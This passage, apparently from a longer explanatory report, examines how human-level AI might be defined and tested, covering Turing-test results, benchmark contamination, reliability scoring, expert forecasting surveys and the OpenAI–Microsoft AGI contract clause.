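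The foundation said at the launch that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas people have to learn without these guarantees. The foundation calls the distance between current AI and the human level a "residual gap" and replaces its tests as the gap narrows. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Each version could serve as a milestone on a roadmap, but the series can't define a fixed endpoint.

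### Does learning within one session count?

Astra's developers finished training it before it saw any of the private games, so whatever it learned about a game was in its notes and its record of play, not in the model's internal settings. Under all three definitions, a system can learn without changing those settings, though some people would disagree. Legg and Hutter's agent is a fixed rule that learns in the sense that its actions come to depend on what has happened to it. Wang and Chollet also define intelligence by how experience changes performance, without specifying where the machine stores that experience.

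A more serious problem is that the games test learning only over a short time. The designers intended people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few. Many human skills, such as speaking Finnish or performing surgery, take years to learn. A person who picks up card games quickly will probably do well at longer courses of study too, but we know this from experience with people, and it may not hold for models. A model that learns from a record of its session may struggle once the record is too long to keep in full, and a short game can't reveal this.

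Wang's definition is the hardest to satisfy because it requires adaptation that never stops. He describes ordinary computation as a process that returns to the same initial state after each run. A model that starts each session with no record of the last one does the same. It learns quickly within a session but carries none of that learning into the next.

Wang is interested in how much one system improves through its own experience. The rise from 0.26 to 99.9 per cent in six months is not learning in this sense either, because it compares an old model with a better one that developers built to replace it.

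Saved notes could close part of the gap. In a separate trial, Astra was allowed to write and run code, and it built a small library of tools for some games. For the maze, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. If Astra could keep such tools and adapt them to the next game, its skill would accumulate without any change to its internal settings.

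To test whether a system gets better at learning from its own experience, a tester could give one copy fifty new games over several weeks and let it keep whatever it chose to save. A second copy would play the same games with its memory wiped after each one. The first copy would be getting better at learning if it needed fewer and fewer actions compared with the second. The comparison is necessary because the later games might be easier.

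## Why is it hard to choose tests that fit a definition?

Applying a definition of human-level AI requires a test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing hoped that a test could replace the definition. To avoid arguing about whether machines can "think", he proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Because the conversation could cover almost any subject, Turing expected a successful machine to have very broad abilities.

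Language models have now passed a careful version of Turing's test, but the researchers who ran it question how well it measures intelligence. Most of the test's problems can also arise in its replacements.

### From Turing's game to the 2026 result

After the 2008 Ann Arbor workshop, one of the meetings that led to the 2012 roadmap, John Laird, Wray and colleagues set out their objections to the Turing test in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*. They called the test informal, imprecise and not designed for easy replication. It covered only some of the characteristics people associate with intelligence, and it lacked a series of smaller challenges that could lead researchers towards the goal. No major project pursuing human-level AI used it, and the main competitors for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, did not seem to be pursuing human-level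 AI.

Laird and colleagues took the point about smaller challenges from the computer scientist Paul Cohen, who had argued in 2005 that Turing's test was a goal rather than a test. Cohen valued it as a reminder of how broad human intelligence is. But a team whose program failed learned nothing about what to fix. The programs of the time were also very far from passing. Cohen told his daughter's name to one entrant in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, and the program couldn't give the name when he asked for it.

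Machines can now pass a Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and witnesses in five-minute games. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

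| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine can also pass when the interrogators are careless, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that these interrogators could spot a weak opponent, and they usually could. Longer conversations did not enable interrogators to reliably spot the better models. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that in 15-minute games they judged GPT-5 to be the human 59 per cent of the time and ELIZA 17 per cent.

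The result is solid, but it is weak evidence of intelligence. GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can only rearrange phrases, yet the two scored about the same. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged a witness to be human because it had made a mistake, so a model that shows too much knowledge is less likely to pass. Bergen told Dolan that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a version with several people and machines, but acknowledges the old criticisms that the test is hard to standardise and a limited proxy for general intelligence.

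### How many tasks are enough?

Narrow skill is fairly easy to test. For example, a tester can play a chess program a hundred times and count its wins. Laird and colleagues expected a human-level system to also teach chess, comment on it and adapt it into new variants. It would need similar versatility in many other subjects, though it could do most things adequately rather than perfectly.

Suppose a system can handle 98 per cent of the kinds of task that people can do. If a tester picks 50 kinds at random, the chance of missing every weakness is

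$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

A tester would need about 150 kinds of task to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one weakness. Two hundred algebra questions would not help much, because they are all one kind of task.

Testers can't choose tasks at random because nobody has a complete list of them. They tend to pick tasks that are easy to write down and mark, so the work benchmarks contain many documents and few conversations with difficult customers. Laird and colleagues pointed out that the field had no measure of how diverse a set of tasks was. Without one, two groups that each call their test broad can't settle which is broader.

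### Answers that the builders supply

Laird and colleagues attribute a system's performance to its fixed machinery, the knowledge its builders put in and the knowledge it has learned. A test score combines all three. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a comparison of four cognitive architectures on a few tasks in one domain. One lesson was that controlling for the knowledge builders put in is both important and difficult.

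Two AI museum guides might each answer 90 out of 100 visitor questions, even though one team spent a year typing in facts about the museum and the other gave its system the catalogue for an afternoon. The scores don't show this difference, but moving both guides to a new museum would. Laird and colleagues therefore suggested measuring how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs before it performs well on a new task.

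The persona in the Turing test trial is a small modern example. Jones and Bergen found it by trying five prompts on seven models, so people had helped decide how the models should seem human. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

Builders can also supply a whole program for each task, as in the "big switch statement" that worried the Knoxville group. Such a bundle could score ten out of ten on a test of ten known tasks and still be unable to do an eleventh. The trouble is that the programmers have done all the work of recognising the problem and finding a method. Using specialised tools is acceptable in itself, since people use calculators.

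It is hard to tell in advance which tests a team could pass with narrow tricks. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, considered the coffee test, story comprehension, the school reading curriculum and unfamiliar video games. Some researchers thought each test seemed impossible to pass without real progress towards AGI, while others thought it seemed open to narrow tricks. The only way to find out was for many people to try hard, over a long time, to pass the tests with such tricks.

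Richard Loosemore, commenting on their article, said he would take a coffee-making robot seriously only if it had a record of learning the skills that lead up to making coffee. Goertzel replied that a team could program the finished skill and have the robot reveal it step by step, as if it were learning. Keeping the tasks secret until the team has finished building the robot is a better defence, because the team can't write a switch statement with a case for every task if it doesn't know the tasks.

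### Questions in the training data

Tests are harder to keep secret from language models, which train on a large share of what people have published. A test can end up in the training data without anyone cheating, a problem called contamination. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, describes evidence of it in GPT-4. On one coding benchmark, the model did substantially better on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. OpenAI had searched the training data for exact copies of test questions, but such a search misses close paraphrases.

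Mitchell also took a business school exam question on which ChatGPT had earned an A+ and wrote another that tested the same concept in different words. ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. Those models are long out of date, but it is still useful to compare a model's performance on old and new questions, and on a famous question and a newly written equivalent.

A system may also find a shortcut in questions it has never seen. One program learned to identify malignant skin tumours partly by looking for a ruler, because pictures of malignant tumours were more likely to include one. Another did well on a reasoning test in which answers containing the word "not" were more often correct. Hiding the questions would not have exposed either program, because the hidden questions would probably have had the same flaw. To expose the first program, testers would have needed pictures of harmless moles next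 to rulers.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, some of which its makers keep private. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), they use the private questions to check whether models are too closely fitted to the public ones. A model that scores 60 per cent on the public questions and 40 per cent on the private ones has probably learned something specific to the public questions, as well as the subjects they cover.

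### Abilities that take months to observe

A tester can run 200 five-minute trials in under 17 hours and vary the conditions each time. If each trial lasts three months, running 200 in sequence would take 50 years. The tester could run copies of the system in parallel, but Laird and colleagues noted that over such periods behaviour depends more and more on experience. Two copies of a household robot that lived with different families might behave so differently that it would be hard to tell how much of their behaviour was due to the design.

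Companies also retire commercial models quickly, so a year-long study of one model could easily outlast it. By the time Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games, OpenAI had already retired GPT-4.5, so they tested GPT-5 instead.

These difficulties help explain why most tests take a single measurement. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, found this surprising, because change is what distinguishes adaptive systems. They wanted tests of how fast a system learns, how much it retains, how well it transfers old knowledge to new tasks and whether new lessons interfere with earlier ones. For instance, one could record how many hours a robot driver needs to learn to drive a van after learning to drive a car, then put it back in the car to see whether the van lessons had made it worse at driving one. A few short tests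 of this kind, spread over several weeks, would reveal things that a single long exam can't.

### Testing a model or a whole system

The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate in the Turing test from 36 to 73 per cent without any change to the model. The choice of harness had a similarly large effect on results in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The claim that "GPT-4.5 passed" is therefore incomplete unless it mentions the persona.

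Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because companies often don't disclose how a product works inside, its parts may be impossible to separate, and users will get the whole product anyway. But they recognise that tools can change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a history exam, the exam tests its ability to search much more than its memory.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) made the opposite choice, although Ryan Burnell worked on that paper too. It used only questions that a model answers in a single turn, so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. Both choices are reasonable. A hospital buying a product should test it with all its tools switched on, while a researcher who wants to know whether a model's memory has improved should switch off the search engine. The scores become misleading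 when one group publishes the first kind, another publishes the second, and a newspaper ranks them together.

### Could partial progress be impossible to measure?

The problems so far are practical, and a careful tester could reduce them. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected a more fundamental problem, which is that general intelligence is "tricky", meaning that it depends sensitively on the details of how a system is built. They proposed that it is tricky because its parts work only in combination.

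They imagined that human-level AGI needs ten components, such as several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. A system with all ten would be human-level, one with eight would be dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They called this dependence *cognitive synergy* and stressed that ten was only an illustration.

A simple calculation shows how such a steep drop could happen. Suppose that every task needs five of the ten components, and that all combinations of five are equally common. A system with $k$ components can then do this share of the tasks:

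$$\frac{\binom{k}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}.$$

A system with nine of the ten components can do half of the tasks, one with eight can do 22 per cent, one with seven 8 per cent, and one with six 2 per cent. A team that had built six components would therefore have almost no results to show.

That alone would make progress look slow, but a good enough test could still detect it. *Tricky* cognitive synergy also assumes that, for any task, somebody can build a system that is much simpler than the six components and performs better. Goertzel and Wigmore thought this plausible because a part that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to make than one that works alone. If they were right, narrow programs would beat half-finished general ones on every test, and a funder who relied on the scores would always fund the wrong team. They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of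 impressive intermediate results. They knew this sounded convenient, and insisted that they would love to have a rigorous way to measure their progress.

The argument fitted the experience of 2011, but it fits general language models badly. These models lack parts that many definitions require, such as lasting memory, yet their scores have risen steadily. Models now exceed 90 per cent on popular older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which presents Humanity's Last Exam as a harder replacement. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best score on that exam rose from 8.3 per cent at its launch in January 2025 to 48.4 per cent by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, general models also improved at freelance projects and unfamiliar games. An incomplete general system can evidently do a great deal,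 just as Henry Molaison had an above-average IQ even though he could barely form new memories.

A defender could reply that language models are narrow systems with an unusually wide range of abilities, not partly built AGIs, so their scores are not evidence against the hypothesis. But if every system that makes visible progress must be on the wrong path, no result could count against the hypothesis until somebody finishes an AGI.

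In the discussion below the article, a reader proposed the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text, as a test that nobody could game. Goertzel answered that people would make small gains by tweaking the compressors' probability models, which would not lead in an interesting way towards AGI. Language models are also probability models of text, and the better a program predicts the next word, the less space it needs to store a passage. Developers achieved general abilities by improving this prediction on an enormous scale. The contest's own entries may have been as narrow as Goertzel expected, but his intuition about which kinds of progress would lead towards AGI was unreliable.

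Specialised programs still win many single tests, as chess engines show, but they do not win when one system has to take a hundred different tests. A large and varied set of tasks therefore avoids much of the problem. Goertzel objected to this approach too, because changing the weights of the tasks would change which system ranked first. That is true when two systems have different strengths, but a system that does worse on every task will rank lower whatever the weights.

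A weaker form of the argument still holds. Even if scores rise with real progress, a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half the work is done. In the ten-component example, a system that scores 50 per cent already has nine-tenths of its parts, and one that scores 2 per cent has more than half.

### Tests that work only on people

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, depends on who takes the test. People who are good at verbal analogies (hand is to glove as foot is to what?) also tend to be good at many other useful things, so an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short analogy test. Goertzel pointed out in the same discussion that programs that solved such analogies reasonably well had no other useful abilities. A program can answer "sock" or "shoe" using statistics about which words occur together.

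Mitchell points out that examiners assume, without noticing, that nobody has memorised a vast collection of related texts and that a person who gets one question right will also get a similar one right. In 2023 a researcher gave GPT-4 forty puzzles that psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. One asks what Sam believes is in a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" when he can't see inside. GPT-4 solved nearly all forty. Other researchers then varied the puzzles systematically and concluded that the model was relying on shallow rules of thumb.

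Tests designed for people can also make machines look worse than they are. A child who can't spell common words probably reads badly. But language models receive text in chunks, not as individual letters, so they may misspell a word or miscount its letters and still understand the page. Burnell and colleagues mention these difficulties with spelling as a flaw in how models perceive text.

Human performance is sometimes a poor standard. Rohrer notes in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that rats can occasionally outperform people at weighing risks against rewards. If a benchmark is based on maximising rewards, machines that improve on human scores might therefore be moving towards a rodent's level of intelligence.

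One remedy comes from the study of children, who, like AI systems, can't explain how they reached an answer. Mitchell quotes the cognitive scientist Michael Frank's advice to give several versions of each question and to vary the underlying concept systematically. In 2023, few people who tested AI did this.

### Right once or right every time

Humanity's First Exam applies much of that advice to very easy questions. It groups its prompts into families of four closely related questions. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, and where a mistake by a leading model would look absurd.

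Researchers scored 18 models in three ways. The five best got 96 to 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent (ranging from 80.5 to 92.4) when every attempt at every question in a family had to be right. When one success in several attempts was enough, they reached 100 per cent. The models therefore had the abilities but did not use them consistently. Across all 18, the gap between the most lenient and strictest scores ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

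These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Kelly also reports that models made significant progress on these weaknesses over the six months before the launch.

Any definition that says a system "can do" what people can do is ambiguous, because "can do" could mean succeeding at least once in several tries, on most tries or on nearly every try. Based on these results, the best models of November 2026 would meet a 95 per cent standard under the first two readings but not the third.

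The right reading depends on whether someone can catch the mistakes. A mathematician can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes a computer check, so an occasional success is enough. A pharmacist can't give a patient four versions of a prescription when only one may be correct. Long jobs also need consistency, because small chances of failure at each step add up, as in the coffee test.

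Predictable errors do less harm than random ones. If a system always fails to read neon signs and never fails at anything else, its owner can have a person read the signs. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, the owner would have to check everything.

A definition that requires reliable competence needs to specify at least how many attempts and test variants the system gets, and what share of them it must get right. It also needs the same numbers for people, because they make mistakes too, for example when they are tired. Most human baselines can't provide these numbers because they come from people who took a test once. To get them, at least some of the people in the sample would have to take several versions of the test on different days.

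### What rival groups could accept

Researchers have a conflict of interest when they choose a test. Rohrer admits that they may be tempted to favour one their own systems do well on. He lists seven features of a useful benchmark. It should reward what the community wants, require a breadth of abilities, produce a number, cost little, be simple to explain, work for primitive as well as advanced systems, and judge performance on a task without favouring a method.

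It is easy to choose a test that doesn't measure what the definition describes. Rohrer imagines a company that measures employees' well-being by counting injuries, and could get a perfect score if nobody did any work. A test should also favor no particular method. This matters most to rival groups, since one that models the brain and one that writes logical rules will accept the same result only if neither method has an advantage.

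Rohrer's list does less to prevent teams from preparing for a test. To prevent this, rival groups could use private questions and an independent party, as in Burnell and colleagues' protocol. But a group that loses on secret questions can't inspect the ones it failed, and may suspect that they were unfair. As a reasonable compromise, the independent party could publish a sample of the questions beforehand and release the rest when new ones replace them. Kelly and colleagues already publish about a fifth of their questions.

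No single test could have every desirable feature. Observing a system for months is expensive, and a broad test is difficult to explain in a sentence. Bieger and colleagues think it is futile to look for one test, or even one standard set, because adaptive systems have too many different purposes. They would rather have a theory of how to construct a test for each purpose. Rohrer suggests adopting several benchmarks that are each useful to many researchers, instead of waiting for one that everybody accepts. His suggestion is easier to act on, and it lets groups share results while they still disagree about which result matters most.

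They would still have to disclose what each system started with, including its training data, prompts and tools, and let the organiser run it repeatedly on variants that its builders had not seen. Laird and colleagues also urged researchers to state exactly what they are claiming. If one group says its system is "more intelligent" than another's, the other group cannot check the claim. If it says its system needs less preparation to learn a new task, both groups can measure that, and the results could prove the claim wrong.

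## How much do forecasts and contracts depend on the definition?

Anyone who forecasts human-level AI, or signs a contract that depends on it, has to define the term. The wording can move the expected date by decades. To isolate the effect of wording, we need to compare answers that similar people gave to different questions at about the same time, because researchers in 2009 and 2026 would disagree for many other reasons.

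### Four milestones at a conference in 2009

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people who attended the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. They asked separately when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, do Nobel-quality science and go beyond the human level.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the median participant gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post on the results, reports that 42 per cent expected AI to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years and 38 per cent expected it to manage third-grade schoolwork in the same period, although the schoolwork might seem likely to come much earlier. With 21 participants, the difference is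 about one person.

The participants agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed about the order of the other three. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gives some of their reasons. One participant thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to hide its superiority to pass for a person. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

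Later results support both remarks. Jones and Bergen's interrogators sometimes took mistakes as a sign of humanity, and language models passed school reading tests long before robots could manage a child's physical play. If experts can't agree on which milestone will come first, we can learn little about the others from a predicted date for one.

The wording of the milestone seems to have mattered more to these experts than money did. When Baum and colleagues asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research, their dates moved by only a few years. (Some of the questionnaires said $1 billion because of a typing error.)

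### All tasks or all occupations?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a much larger survey, found a much larger gap. It was conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey described the same level of ability in two ways and assigned the questions at random. In the tasks version, the milestone arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the occupations version, it arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. In both versions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what society would adopt.

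| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by (2016 survey) | 2061 | 2136 |

If respondents took the words literally, they should have expected the occupations milestone no later than the tasks milestone, but they put it 69 years later. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job too.

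The gap between tasks and occupations appears in the raw survey answers as well as in the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers to get the year 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that when respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

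Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Perhaps those who answered the occupations question were allowing for wars and other disasters. We can check roughly how likely they would have to think a disaster was. The median respondent gave the tasks milestone a 50 per cent chance within 40 years, and the occupations milestone a 10 per cent chance within 50. If $q$ is the chance that science escapes disruption, and the two milestones are really the same, then

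$$0.10 \ge q \times 0.50, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le 0.20.$$

The typical respondent would have to expect an 80 per cent chance of a major disruption to science within 50 years. Some researchers may be that gloomy, but most probably are not.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare and management. Respondents might also have pictured tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work, which robots still do badly, but that doesn't explain why so many of them chose desk jobs.

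A third possibility is that people answered the occupations question as if it asked about adoption, despite the instruction. This is more plausible because specialists have made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question explicitly excluded deployment.

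The earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just imagined such a job, they would probably give a later date for "all" jobs. Together with the confusion about adoption, this seems the most plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it.

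Respondents didn't seem to realise how much they disagreed. Only 10 per cent thought they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher about when the tasks milestone would arrive, yet in Adamczewski's figures the middle 70 per cent of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Respondents were even more divided on the occupations milestone, with one cluster almost certain that it would arrive by 2100 and another almost certain that it would not.

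Adamczewski found that the tasks result got far more coverage than the occupations result, so most readers saw only the earlier date. He prefers to combine the two, which gives a median of 2073 with a different method of averaging. He also recommends reporting a range, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A range is better than a single year, but combining the answers makes sense only if both groups had the same event in mind, and the 69-year gap between the two results suggests they didn't.

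Even with one definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 50 per cent chance of the tasks milestone 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

These opinions date from 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Grace says in *FAQ* that she ran the survey again in 2024 and that the results are "coming soon". The April 2026 review still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

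### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its two best-known questions on AGI each list four specific achievements instead of using general phrases such as "every task".

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
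| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average across a broad set of exam-style questions |
| Mathematics or code | A 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems right on the first answer |
| Playing or building | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

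Both questions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. The weaker question has also been renamed. Its early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, offered these achievements as a definition of AGI. The current version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), describes a system with these achievements as only weakly general.

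The forecasts have moved back and forth, as the medians on Metaculus show.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Early 2026 | June 2028 | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The stronger criteria added between three and six years, depending on when people made the forecast. The forecast dates haven't moved steadily closer. The median for the stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was once as early as April 2030. The median for the weaker one was 18 October 2025 when a related play-money market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, opened. Both questions were still open in mid-2026.

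People disagree about which of the four conditions is the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, because that is the only one with an opponent. One bettor on Manifold thought it was *Montezuma's Revenge* combined with the requirement for a unified system. A specialised Atari player such as Agent57 doesn't meet that requirement, because it can't discuss its SAT answers.

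Some of the conditions can also exclude a system that plainly has the ability. A language model may have read hundreds of SAT papers during training. It would then fail the condition that it has read fewer than ten, even if it answered every question on a new paper correctly. An outsider would also struggle to check how many it had read. Likewise, a model that always admits to being an AI when asked will fail a Turing test.

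The human standard is also odd. The weaker question describes its conditions as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", but one of them is a 75th-percentile score on the SAT. By definition, three-quarters of the students who sit the test score below that, so many graduates might find the condition quite hard.

The stronger question has changed since it opened. A version in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires an average of 90 per cent on the knowledge test and at least 75 per cent on every subject. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the 75 per cent minimum had been dropped by February 2026. A system that averaged 92 per cent but got 60 in law would fail under the old rule and pass under the new one. Forecasts from before and after the change therefore concern slightly different events, even though they appear on the same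 graph.

### What the 2026 panel had to predict

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the most careful recent survey. In April and May, the institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). News coverage of the results in June focused on 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

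The milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with how well people did those tasks in 2025, and running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The event occurs when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

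The dates also depend on a condition. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100, and 2050 is the median date *if it does*. By 2050, then, the chance is about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40$ per cent. To find when the overall chance reaches 50 per cent, we need the year by which the conditional chance is

$$\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 62.5\%.$$

The experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so it would reach 62.5 per cent around 2057. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from different questions, but it moves the headline date back about seven years, even though the experts' forecasts are unchanged.

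The same experts gave a much earlier date for a narrower milestone. They expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Superforecasters said 2028. Both dates may have been too late. The experts' median forecast for the longest such task by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

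The 2050 date is not directly comparable with those from older surveys, because the standard has become much harder to meet. In a poll from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. A 2019 survey, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, asked about machines that could beat the median paid worker on over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. The 2026 panel had to imagine one system beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk job. An expert could therefore have become much more optimistic about AI since 2013 and still give a later date.

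Collections of forecasts tend to hide such differences. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that participants in the group's earlier survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That is twenty years before the panel's date, but the participants were different people, so wording can't explain the whole gap. FutureSearch tracks how individual forecasters change their minds and puts their dates on one chart under a shared definition of AGI, which it admits is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

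### When money depended on AGI

A forecaster who chooses a poor definition loses some points or a little credibility. OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars riding on theirs.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a contract clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The history starts in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's Charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. The companies also had opposite interests in when AGI was declared, since an early declaration would free OpenAI from its obligations and a late one would let Microsoft keep using the technology.

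In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. Under the agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion.

A $100 billion profit threshold is a poor definition of intelligence because profit depends on competition as well as on what a system can do. Suppose two companies have identical human-level systems. One has no competitors and makes $100 billion, while the other has ten and sells its system at cost. Only the first would have AGI under this definition. A narrow program that was extremely good at trading shares might also qualify.

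The profit threshold was more sensible as a contract term. Microsoft had agreed to give up its rights when OpenAI succeeded, and the threshold meant that OpenAI could not claim success until its systems could repay the early investors in full. But the threshold still left room for argument, because the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, and someone would have had to judge how much money a system could make before it had made it.

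Microsoft and OpenAI revised their arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) explained that, under the new terms, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, but it could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft did not say in the announcement what test the panel would apply.

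The panel's job did not last long. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing whether it had been reached were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced another agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though no longer exclusively. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI may now also offer all its services through any cloud provider.

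The companies may have had several reasons for the change, but the terms they announced tie the licence and the payments to calendar dates and a sum of money. Neither company has to prove what counts as AGI to know when the licence and the payments end.

### Precise criteria and vague ones

A precise criterion is easy to settle, but a system can meet it without having the ability it stands for. Some forecasters expect exactly this of the stronger Metaculus question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that eventually meets the four conditions will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. Its bettors put the chance at 76 per cent. It is a tiny play-money market, so the number is only an illustration, but it shows how much can depend on the difference. Metaculus forecasters gave an even chance that a system would meet the conditions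 by November 2030. If only 24 per cent of such systems would really be AGI, and no system could be AGI without meeting the conditions first, the chance of AGI by that date would be

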